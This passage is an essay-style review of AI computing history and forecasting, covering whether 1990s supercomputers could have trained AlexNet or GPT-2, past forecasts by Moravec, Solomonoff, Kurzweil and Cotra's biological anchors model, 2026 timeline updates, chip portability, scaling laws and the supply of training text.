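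A smaller language model comes closer. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a contest to train a network of 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it gives the correct next word or piece of a word a typical probability of about one in 27. In early 2024 this took 45 minutes on eight H100s, and by autumn 2025 competitors had cut it to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By the same reasoning, that run used at most about 10^18 FLOP, which would have taken the CM-5 up to seven months. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, warns that the contest misses effects that appear only at larger scale, and that competitors tune their programs to the benchmark. The smallest GPT-2 writes grammatical text that soon becomes incoherent, so in 1993 it would have been a striking research result but of little use as a product.

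By 2005, BlueGene/L, a $290 million computer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, could have trained the full GPT-2 in 41 days by dynomight's estimate, or about 79 days using Epoch AI's figure. The laboratory wanted the computer for nuclear weapons research, and nobody had invented the transformer. But dynomight thinks these reasons don't fully explain why nobody trained such a model, because someone who had known it was possible would probably have worked out the rest. When the United States decided to land on the moon, its engineers already understood the physics and could justify the cost. In 2000 nobody knew what a good language model would cost, how to build one or how good it would be. Cheaper computing let researchers try small experiments, and the results attracted people and money for larger ones.

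GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text, roughly seven billion words, is a tiny fraction of what Google had collected by 2006, though a reader of dynomight's post doubted that anyone could have collected that much in 2005. In 1993, 40 gigabytes would have been several times more than most laboratories had.

### Transformers on much older computers

Hobbyists have run the method behind GPT-2 on machines older than any Connection Machine. daily.dev, a site that summarises programming posts, describes a single-layer transformer written in assembly language for the PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. It had to fit in 32 kilobytes of memory. The programmer replaced floating-point numbers with scaled whole numbers and looked up logarithms and exponentials in precomputed tables. He also set each layer's learning rate by hand, because Adam, the method that AdamW extends, stores extra numbers for every weight.

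A network with 1,216 weights learned to reverse a row of digits in 350 rounds of training, which took five and a half minutes on a PDP-11/34A. On a PDP-11/44 from 1979, the same network took about three and a half minutes to train and reversed eight digits with 100 percent accuracy. *MacMind*, by hammer32, describes training a transformer of the same size on a 1989 Macintosh, using the scripting language of HyperCard, Apple's program for making interactive cards. The transformer learned to reorder a list by reversing the binary digits of each position, so that the item at position 3 (011) moves to position 6 (110).

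A programmer in 1979 could reverse eight digits with a few instructions, so a network that learned to do it in minutes would have impressed hardly anyone. The experiments are good evidence that transformers did not need modern hardware to work, but they provide no evidence that anyone would have found such small ones useful. GPT-2 had over a million times as many weights as the PDP-11's network.

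### What follows for the four explanations

Computing power was the main obstacle to language models. Ninety days on the CM-5, the fastest computer of 1993, would have provided about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP, some 4,000 times too little for GPT-2 as OpenAI trained it and up to 190 times too little with the methods of 2026. For image recognition, the same 90 days were nearly enough, given the data and the methods. But the CM-5 was very costly, and hardly any AI researcher could have had it to themselves for that long. Robin Hanson asked Moravec whose computer is supposed to set the pace of AI, and the answer matters a great deal here. No neural network from before 1995 for which Epoch AI gives a figure would have taken much more than five minutes to train on the CM-5.

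Poor fit between machine and method explains part of the 62 years the CM-2 would have needed to train AlexNet. The same hardware multiplied large matrices at over 5 gigaflop/s, about twenty times the speed of Zhang and colleagues' training program. A perfect program might therefore have trained AlexNet in about three years, still too long for repeated experiments. The CM-5 was far faster and used standard processors, so by 1993 poor fit was a much weaker explanation for failure.

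The lack of data was a real obstacle for images, but money might have removed it. The Census Bureau expected to pay its clerks 68 cents an answer. At that rate, labeling 1.2 million photographs would have cost about $800,000, less than a fifth of the price of a $5 million Connection Machine. Someone would also have had to find and scan the photographs. No one had a reason to spend the money, because no one had shown that a network could learn from that many photographs.

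Better methods cut the computing needed to match AlexNet's accuracy about 44-fold, and GPT-2's at least twentyfold. They would have turned image recognition from a task barely feasible on the CM-5 into a weekend's work, but GPT-2 would still have been out of reach. An owner who had to discover these methods by experiment on such slow machines would have been much worse off than one who was given them. For images, the most useful thing to know might have been that the method would work, since that would have justified collecting the photographs and spending three months on the fastest computer in the world.

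## Forecasts from computing power and how they have fared

When the parallel machines were new or still being planned, several researchers tried to predict when computers would match the brain. They estimated how much computing a brain does, compared that with existing computers, and extrapolated from the falling price of computing. Most of the predicted dates have now passed. Each forecast needs separate scores for hardware and AI, because hardware of the predicted power and price can arrive on time without the expected AI.

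### What the forecasters assumed

Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978) measures computing power by unpredictability, so that the same measure applies to brains and machines. A device that can move to any of *N* equally likely states in a step lasting *t* seconds has a power of log₂ *N* / *t* bits a second. A PDP-10 took about a microsecond to carry out an instruction, which combined one of 32 commands with one of 16 registers and one of 262,144 memory locations. That makes 27 million bits a second, which Moravec cut to about 8.5 million, mainly because different instructions can have the same result. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, or 40 trillion bits a second. The ratio is nearly five million, but he called it about a million, which agreed better with his estimate from human vision.

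At the time, a million dollars would buy about a thousand small computers, each slightly less powerful than a PDP-10. Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and tenfold in the next five. On that forecast, a million dollars would buy the computing power of a brain by about 1988.

Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, was more cautious. He expected the price of computing power to fall ten-thousandfold over twenty years, which would put a $10 million computer of the required power at the start of the 21st century. He also predicted "truly smart machines" by 2010, basing that date on evolution rather than prices. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach humans. He matched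 the first three stages to electronic switching in 1920, computers in 1950 and semi-intelligent machines in 1980, so the next thirty-year step ended in 2010.

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI began as a field, relied on hardware much less. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, guessed that hardware with a brain's power would cost $10 million in 1985 and that its price would halve every four years. He thought the bottleneck was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, which would most likely take 2 to 25 years to develop. He expected machines that could improve themselves and machines that could read almost any English text five to ten years after that, and a machine near human level in fields such as mathematics and science a few years later. Together, these estimates put the likelier dates for that last machine between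 the mid-1990s and the early 2020s.

The highest estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain came from Schwartz, DARPA's computing chief, in a 1988 issue of *Daedalus*. He estimated that each of the brain's 100 billion neurons did the equivalent of about 10 million arithmetic operations a second, or 10^18 in total. He warned that his estimates were uncertain by a factor of about 100, and that a far slower machine might be enough if someone found out what the neurons were computing. Waltz used this figure in the same issue and calculated that five Connection Machines, costing $20 million, would be four million times too slow. If computers became a thousand times faster every ten years, as DARPA hoped, a $20 million machine would match the brain's speed by 2012. Enough memory would have cost about $20 trillion in 1988, and Waltz expected it to cost $20 million by 2017. He thought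 the software would take well beyond 2017, and that the finished machine might need twenty years of education, as a person does.

DARPA's own forecast was more modest. Its 1988 study of neural networks recommended spending $400 million on them over eight years, according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*. The study projected that within five years a network could approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system, which would be enough to recognise targets and monitor a battlefield.

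Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of machines that read text and recognise speech, estimated the brain's speed from its neural connections. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. Ricoh's neural computer of the time was about 150 million times slower. He expected the number of computing elements on a chip and the speed of each one to double every 18 months, so that neural computers would quadruple in power over the same period. On that basis, a personal machine would match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019.

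Moravec based his later forecasts on the retina. *The Universal Robot* repeats the estimate from his 1988 book *Mind Children* that matching the human brain requires ten trillion operations a second. In *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In 1998 he raised the requirement tenfold.

| Forecast | Basis of the requirement | Operations per second | Predicted date and price |
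|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976, revised 1978 | Switching in neurons; human vision | about 10^12 | 1988, $1 million |
| Moravec, 1978 | The same | about 10^12 | about 2000, $10 million |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | A guess at the price | none given | 2005, several hundred thousand dollars |
| Waltz, 1988, using Schwartz's figure | Connections between neurons | 10^18 | 2012, $20 million |
| DARPA's study, 1988 | A bee's nervous system | none given | 1993, no price |
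| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10^13 | before 2010, $10 million; 2030, $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | Connections between neurons | 2 × 10^16 | 2012, personal machine |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | 2020s, cheap machine |

### Scoring the hardware

The prices of real machines allow a rough check of most of these forecasts. IBM's ASCI White, finished in 2000, cost $110 million and had a peak of about 12 trillion FLOP/s, so $10 million bought about one trillion FLOP/s. Moravec recorded that in 2004 Virginia Tech joined 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that passed 10 trillion FLOP/s for about $6 million. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could do more than 10 trillion FLOP/s, and in January 2025 Nvidia began selling one that does about 100 trillion for $1,999. A thousand H100s together reach 10^18 FLOP/s at reduced precision. At roughly $30,000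 each in 2023, they cost about $30 million, compared with about $50 million for Waltz's budget after inflation.

| Forecast | Predicted | Hardware arrived | AI in the predicted year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976–78 | 1988 | by 2004 at the latest | Robots that could follow a white line |
| Moravec, 1978 | about 2000 | about 2000 | World-class chess; dictation software |
| Solomonoff | 2005 | 2005, if 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s is enough | Web search; spam filters that learn |
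| Waltz | 2012 | about 2023 | AlexNet |
| DARPA's study | 1993 | 1993, on the fastest computer | Networks that read digits |
| Moravec, 1988, supercomputer | before 2010 | 2004 | Useful but poor machine translation |
| Moravec, 1988, personal computer | 2030 | 2017 to 2020 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | 2012 | not by the end of 2026 | AlexNet |
| Moravec, 1998 | 2020s | about 2025 | Fluent conversation, programming, research mathematics |

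A bee has about a million neurons and very roughly a billion connections. The CM-5 at Los Alamos could hold a billion weights and, at its benchmark speed, could have passed signals through all of them about thirty times a second. DARPA's date for a bee-scale network was therefore right for one very expensive computer. But nobody in 1993 knew how to set the weights so that the network would behave like a bee, which can evade a threat and choose its own route.

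Kurzweil's forecast missed because he assumed that both the number of elements per dollar and their speed would keep doubling every 18 months, and neither did. At the 1.5-fold yearly improvement per dollar that chips have shown more recently, his 150-million-fold gap would take 46 years to close, until 2038. The $1,999 card is about 200 times too slow to meet his estimate, and using less precise numbers would narrow that gap but not close it. Moravec was also optimistic in the 1990s. His *Power and Presence* (1998) reported that computing power for a given price was doubling every year. That pace did not last, and his date held up partly because graphics cards supplied far more arithmetic per dollar than ordinary processors did.

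Forecasters did much better over short periods. Schwartz thought the largest supercomputers of the next decade would probably not exceed a trillion operations a second, and according to Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the fastest in December 1997 ran at 1.5 trillion. Bell's teraflop forecast, made in 1989, was only about a year early. In *1995 Observations on Supercomputing Alternatives*, Bell (1996) calculated that the machine Sandia had ordered from Intel would give 1.2 teraflop/s for $30 million, the price he had set.

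Bell's wager with Hillis was also a hardware forecast, and its terms matter for judging who won. *Upside* described it as a bet about which kind of machine would be fastest. In his 1992 paper *Massively Parallel Computers*, Bell wrote that the bet was about whether traditional supercomputers or massively parallel ones would supply more total computing by 1995, measured in FLOP per month. His 1996 review gives no such total, but it describes a market in which Thinking Machines and its rival Kendall Square Research had both filed for bankruptcy, while makers of traditional supercomputers were still releasing new models. Bell therefore probably won on the written terms too.

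Hillis was right that the largest computers would use many processors working in parallel. Intel's machine for Sandia had 9,072 processors and a delivery date of November 1996, less than a year after the bet ended. The system that trained Grok 4 had about 200,000 GPUs. He was wrong about the date, and also about the kind of processor, since both machines used chips that their makers also sold by the million.

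### Scoring the AI

Every forecast of human-level ability that was due before 2020 failed. Not all of them can fairly be counted as failed predictions of AI, because most of the forecasters treated the hardware and the program as separate problems. Kurzweil wrote that speed and memory "will not automatically result in human-level intelligence". Waltz expected hardware to be the easiest part. Moravec was bolder in 1978, because he thought researchers with enough computing power would find the programs by experiment.

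The 2004 cluster counts against Moravec's forecast because it met his 1988 requirement at a price a university could pay, and AI did not change. He pointed out that such machines were "not available for robotics work", and that his own company's vehicles ran on about a billion operations a second, which he rated as the brainpower of a guppy. This partly answers the objection, but a better answer is that all these forecasters estimated the computing power needed to *run* a program like the mind, and training an AI that learns takes vastly more. A computer doing 10^14 FLOP/s would take about 160,000 years to perform the training run for Grok 4.

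### The biological anchors model

Cotra's 2020 forecast corrected this mistake. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her model compares two quantities for each year *t*:

affordable FLOP = spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar

required FLOP = requirement in 2020 ÷ 2^((*t* − 2020)/*h*)

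Here *h* is the number of years algorithmic progress takes to halve the requirement. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year the first quantity overtakes the second. Since nobody knew the requirement, Cotra used six estimates, or anchors, and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as one brain does while growing up | 5% |
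| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting seconds | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with longer examples | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with much longer examples | 15% |
| Genome | The network has about as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computing of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

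The remaining 10 percent covered the chance that none of these would be enough. The lifetime anchor shows why she could not simply use the amount of computation a brain does while growing up. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3's training run was within a factor of ten of that, and GPT-3 plainly lacked a person's abilities. The evolution anchor is at the other extreme, at about 10^41 FLOP. The three neural network anchors differ in how much experience the program must go through before it can tell whether it did well. It can check a prediction of the next word in a moment, but when learning to run a company it might need months to find out whether a decision was good.

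Her first median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040. In a published discussion in 2023, she estimated that a related milestone, AI that could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs, was about 13 years away.

A simplified run of the model explains most of the error. *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page about this dispute, gives her training requirement as roughly 10^33 FLOP for a program that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s. She assumed that spending would double about every two years, up to a limit, that FLOP per dollar would double about every two and a half years, and that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years. Together these trends shrink the gap between required and available compute about 2.5-fold a year. Starting from the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025, the gap closes in about 2040. The larger anchors and the limit on spending pushed her overall median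 ten years later.

But *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods had been cutting the computing needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Using that rate in the same calculation from 2020 onward moves the date from 2040 to about 2030. If training compute also keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, the date becomes 2028. Cotra used a slower rate because progress on a fixed test may not carry over to harder tasks that nobody can yet do. Her caution was sensible, and it accounts for most of the difference between the dates.

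### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that forecasters can learn nothing from the brain's computing power about when someone will find a method for building AI. He accepted that Cotra had improved on Moravec by separating training from running. But in his view, a researcher who understood intelligence completely might need little computing power, one who understood almost nothing might need as much as evolution used, and the brain's figure has no special significance between those extremes. He made the same point about energy, since the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict when AI will arrive by asking when a computer could run on 20 watts.

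Yudkowsky wrote that the same reasoning had earlier misled Moravec into forecasting human-level AI in 2010. This is only partly fair. *Mind Children* gave 2010 as the date for a $10 million supercomputer, and predicted that machines would surpass people in every important way within about fifty years, or by about 2038. In 1978 Moravec did give 2010 as the date for smart machines, but he based it on the evolutionary analogy.

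Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the research, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He claimed less for the model than its critics supposed, and agreed that it could not predict when someone would find an efficient method. He valued it as a loose upper limit on when AI would arrive. If known methods, used wastefully on an enormous scale, would probably be enough, then AI is likely by the year that scale becomes affordable, and a cleverer idea could only bring the date forward. This also gave him an argument against people who thought transformative AI this century was a fantasy.

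Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether applying more computing power to existing methods would keep producing more capable systems without a new idea. Language models since 2021 have supported Karnofsky on that point, since their makers have mostly enlarged and refined the transformer, a design from 2017. The size of Cotra's error supports Yudkowsky, because she was most wrong about how fast people would find better methods. The early arrival of capable AI doesn't favor either side, since Karnofsky's upper limit allowed for it and Yudkowsky had said he expected AI well before 2050.

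### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, now gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters involved thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down a great deal. Before this update, even the forecaster with the earliest date had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026).

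The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, got much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. "Every occupation" is a demanding condition, and the institute polled its panel in April and May, about half a year before the AI Futures Project's update. Even so, the panel's dates are about two decades later than the project's, which is too large a gap for the wording to explain.

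These forecasts rest on computing power much less directly than Cotra's did. Survey respondents give a date and decide for themselves what matters. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Computing power still matters because AI researchers need chips for their experiments, but the forecast no longer depends on when a training run will reach a particular size.

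Solomonoff wrote down this mechanism in 1985. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as members, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Then:

d*c*/d*t* = *R* *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* *c*

The first line means that money buys new scientists, and more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when more scientists work on it. With *A* = 0.173, a community of constant size halves the price every four years. Combining the two lines gives:

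d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Because of the square, growth accelerates so fast that *c* becomes infinite after a finite time, about 11 years if *R* = 0.1. Solomonoff knew that his equations would stop applying before *c* became infinite, and expected it to grow at least a hundredfold first. They leave out anything that money and extra scientists cannot speed up.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its progress and credited one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

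### Which older forecasts look better now

Moravec's later forecasts have gained the most credibility. In 1998 he said that cheap machines would have enough computing power in the 2020s. They did, within a few years of AI becoming able to hold a conversation and write programs. His 1988 forecast, which gave a date fifty years away, looked wildly early for decades, but is now too late by the AI Futures Project's estimate.

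He was also somewhat lucky. The requirements in the first table run from 10^12 to 10^18, a millionfold range that takes 34 years to cover at 1.5-fold growth a year, so at least one forecaster was likely to get close to the right decade. The match also depends on counting the cheap machine that runs a program and ignoring the data centre that trained it.

Solomonoff predicted a machine near human level in mathematics and science by the early 2020s at the latest, and he missed by only a few years. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics right, which would typically take a world expert up to a day each. But machines that learned from almost any English text arrived before anyone had the general theory that he thought must come first. He was right that programs would have to learn the meanings of words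 from context, because people could never write them all down.

Waltz now looks right about the most important point, that the software would take until well after 2017, and that programs would need to learn most of their structure for themselves. He also thought machines would have to see, hear and touch before they could learn from experience, but language models have learned a great deal from text alone.

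The forecasts about robots have been the least accurate. The summary of Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, an article from about 1999, gives 2050 as the date when robot brains begin to rival human intelligence, while the text gives 2040. The article also predicted that by 2010, robots the size of people, with roughly the mind of a lizard, would dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. By 2010, shops were selling small robots that vacuumed the floor.

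## Whether the same limits hold now

The training run for Grok 4 used about a billion times as much computing as the CM-5 could have supplied in 90 days. Compute-based forecasts extend that growth, so they assume that nothing else will hold AI back. Other problems held AI back on the parallel machines, where each program suited only one computer, training examples were scarce, and nobody yet knew the best methods. All three could slow AI again, however fast computing power grows.

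### Moving programs between chips

In 1990, researchers had to rewrite a neural network program for almost every new parallel machine. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how far this was still true for Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), which Google designed for neural networks. They took about 60 functions from each of three widely used machine-learning libraries, the 20 most used plus a random sample of the rest, and ran the libraries' own tests on both kinds of chip.

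| Library | Functions failing wholly or partly on the GPU | Functions failing wholly or partly on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Code that ran could still be very slow. When the team moved PyTorch functions from the GPU to the TPU, 81 percent became more than ten times slower. A sorting function's running time rose from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds, although some of the increase may be time spent once on preparing code for the TPU. The function for a convolutional layer, one of the main calculations in image recognition, took only about one and a half times as long. Popular functions were no more reliable than rare ones. On the TPU, 46 percent of PyTorch's most used functions failed wholly or partly, as did a third of TensorFlow's on the GPU, so even researchers who used only common functions could not count on moving a program. Failure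 rates were nearly the same on a newer Nvidia chip.

The libraries in that test date from 2022 and early 2023. Moving code now takes people much less work, because AI agents can do a lot of it. In September 2026, the public record for factoring an RSA number (a product of two large primes, used in cryptography) was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs.

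Factoring is a favourable case, because anyone can check the answer with one multiplication. The factoring work also moved a program onto the dominant kind of chip, so it is weak evidence of how easily software can move off it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is a better test. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Answering users is easier than training, though, because a fault spoils one answer rather than a training run of several months. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

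Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects new dependencies to form around the AI systems that write software. Even so, a group like the one that fitted its GF11 program to the hardware by hand would now have far more help.

### Chips built around one kind of arithmetic

Agents cannot rewrite the chip itself. In a post for Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe a loop in which methods that rely on multiplying matrices do well because chips are best at it, and companies then design the next chips to do even more of it. Yazdanbakhsh warns in *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) that hardware designed for the transformers of 2020 may soon be out of date if newer models handle attention differently. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that can run only transformers.

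Amdahl's formula shows how much a chip can favor one method over another. Suppose a chip multiplies matrices 50 times faster than an ordinary processor and does everything else at the same speed. A method that spends 95 percent of its time on matrix multiplication runs 14.5 times faster on the chip, while one that spends half its time on it runs only about twice as fast. The chip therefore speeds up the first method about seven times as much, even if the second is the better idea.

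The post also gives reasons to concentrate on one design. When everyone improves the same chips and libraries, the improvements add up, and most ideas compete on equal terms. Researchers have found ways to turn many problems into matrix multiplication, so the design is less restrictive than it sounds.

A new method that needed different arithmetic would still be better placed than neural networks were in 1990. It could run slowly on GPUs, and a small demonstration might be enough to attract funding, since AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on hardware. Designing and producing a new chip takes several years, so the need for one would probably only delay the method. That delay matters to a forecast only if today's methods stop improving and a different one has to replace them.

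### What more computing buys

In his 1985 equations, Solomonoff assumed that money spent on computing would buy artificial scientists at a predictable rate, but he had no measurements to check this against. Researchers now have measurements of something related. They have used experiments to fit formulas, called scaling laws, that link the computing used in training to the quality of the result.

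Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known one in January 2020. They trained transformers of many sizes and recorded the loss, a number that gets smaller as the network gives more probability to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). They found that the loss fell as a power of the training compute *C*:

loss = constant × *C*^−0.05

Raising *C* tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A network with a loss of 3.28 typically gives the correct token a probability of one in 27. With ten times the computing, the loss falls to 2.92 and the probability rises to one in 19. Another tenfold increase raises it to about one in 13.5. According to *The scaling hypothesis*, a research note reviewing the evidence, the relationship held over seven orders of magnitude. The law cannot hold forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable, so the loss must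 level off above zero.

Laboratories use these scaling laws to plan. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. Moravec and Kurzweil had no way to test their forecasts on a small scale first.

Hooker, whose 2020 essay blamed unsuitable chips for the long wait for deep learning, doubts that more computing will keep producing gains. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she criticised laws that single out AI models by their training compute, such as the European Union's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. She found that small models increasingly beat much larger ones over two years of scores on a public ranking of openly available models. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. She credited cleaner data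 and better training techniques, which can make up for a smaller network.

Counting weights overstates the gap in computing, however. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At 6 FLOP per weight for each token, the rate used earlier for the parallel machines, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. Llama had 4 percent of Falcon's weights but used nearly a fifth as much computing. Meta also trained a 70-billion-weight version with the same methods and text, and it beat the 8-billion one. Hooker's comparison is therefore good evidence that methods and data improved quickly between 2023 and 2024, but it does little to show that a bigger run with the same methods no longer helped.

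Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, goes further and argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss during training, while people care about whether a model can do a task. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's commentary on the essay, quotes her as calling results on real tasks "murky or inconsistent". In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) similarly think experiments can refute the claim that error falls as a power of computing, but not the claim that new abilities will then appear, because nobody says which abilities or when.

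Some of the apparent suddenness of new abilities comes from how tests are scored. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford pointed out that many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole number right about 3 percent of the time. At 70 percent accuracy per digit it scores 17 percent, and at 90 percent it scores 59 percent, so steady improvement can look like a leap. A forecaster who knows this can predict some abilities better, but still has to guess what accuracy per step a useful product needs.

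Constant returns on a logarithmic scale also get expensive. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, scaling has clearly worked, but the gains look small given that each step along the horizontal axis of the usual graph multiplies the computing. In that sense, returns have been diminishing since 2020. Companies have kept paying because small reductions in loss turned out to be worth a lot.

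People have declared those reductions disappointing before. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after GPT-3, many readers first dismissed the model as a huge waste of computing for moderate gains on benchmarks. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said much the same of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The following year's models were clearly better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on an index of difficult tasks in September 2026, against 30 for its previous model of the same class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In July, according to FutureSearch, Google's parent company had called the Gemini 4 training run its "most ambitious pre-training run yet".

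Size alone does not explain such results. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a post on the AI researcher Beren Millidge's site, a bigger run does not improve a model as automatically as people assume. By June 2026 Hooker was running her own company, Adaption, and her argument had shifted towards cost. Goldman (2026) reports in *Why are AI bills exploding?* that she said about 90 percent of problems are "very easy" and do not need a massive model. Rodrigo Liang, who runs the chip company SambaNova, replied that scale still matters for now and that the biggest models are not going away soon. Hooker sells efficient models and Liang sells hardware for large ones, so both have a commercial interest in their positions. They agree that smaller models will take over part of the work, which would change who needs computing without reducing how much it improves frontier models.

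### How much text is left

Scaling laws can also be used to estimate how much data a training run needs. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger network and more text. They concluded that the two should grow in proportion, with about 20 tokens of text per weight. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion and had used about as much computing. Kaplan's team had advised growing the network much faster than the data, so the recipe based on the first scaling law was fairly wasteful.

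With 20 tokens per weight, a run on *D* tokens has *D*/20 weights, and the training compute is:

6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3 *D*²

The data needed grows only as the square root of the computing used. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would need about 41 trillion tokens if all of the computing went on text. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a data centre in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia chips, will allow runs of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. A text-only run of that size would need about 115 trillion tokens.

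Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year, so the text needed grows about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the text needed would rise from 115 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in a year and a half, using up the stock by about 2028. Villalobos and his colleagues reached the same median date by a more careful method.

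This date is uncertain. Experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023 showed that a network can read the same text up to four times and learn almost as much as from fresh text, though the 300 trillion figure already allows for some repetition. A company can also train a larger network on less text than Hoffmann's rule recommends and lose only a little. On the other hand, many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so they do less arithmetic per token and get through the text faster on the same computing budget.

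The supply of text looks enormous beside what researchers had in 1990, when a few laboratories were beginning to collect billions of words. It is also older than people tend to think. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google showed that translation kept improving as his team trained on more words, up to more than a trillion, and that each equal step in quality took twice as much text. In 2007, about ten years before the transformer, Google trained a language model on 2 trillion tokens, about as many as some modern models use. That system stored counts of short phrases, and no amount of extra text would have turned it into a chatbot.

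### Making new data

Companies expect to get past the shortage by having models produce training data, but errors may build up when a model learns from another model's output. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that quality collapsed within a few generations when each model trained only on text from the previous one. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then repeated the experiment but added the synthetic text to the original human text instead of replacing it, and quality did not collapse. Developers also keep the human text, so collapse is more a risk of careless data collection than a limit on synthetic data.

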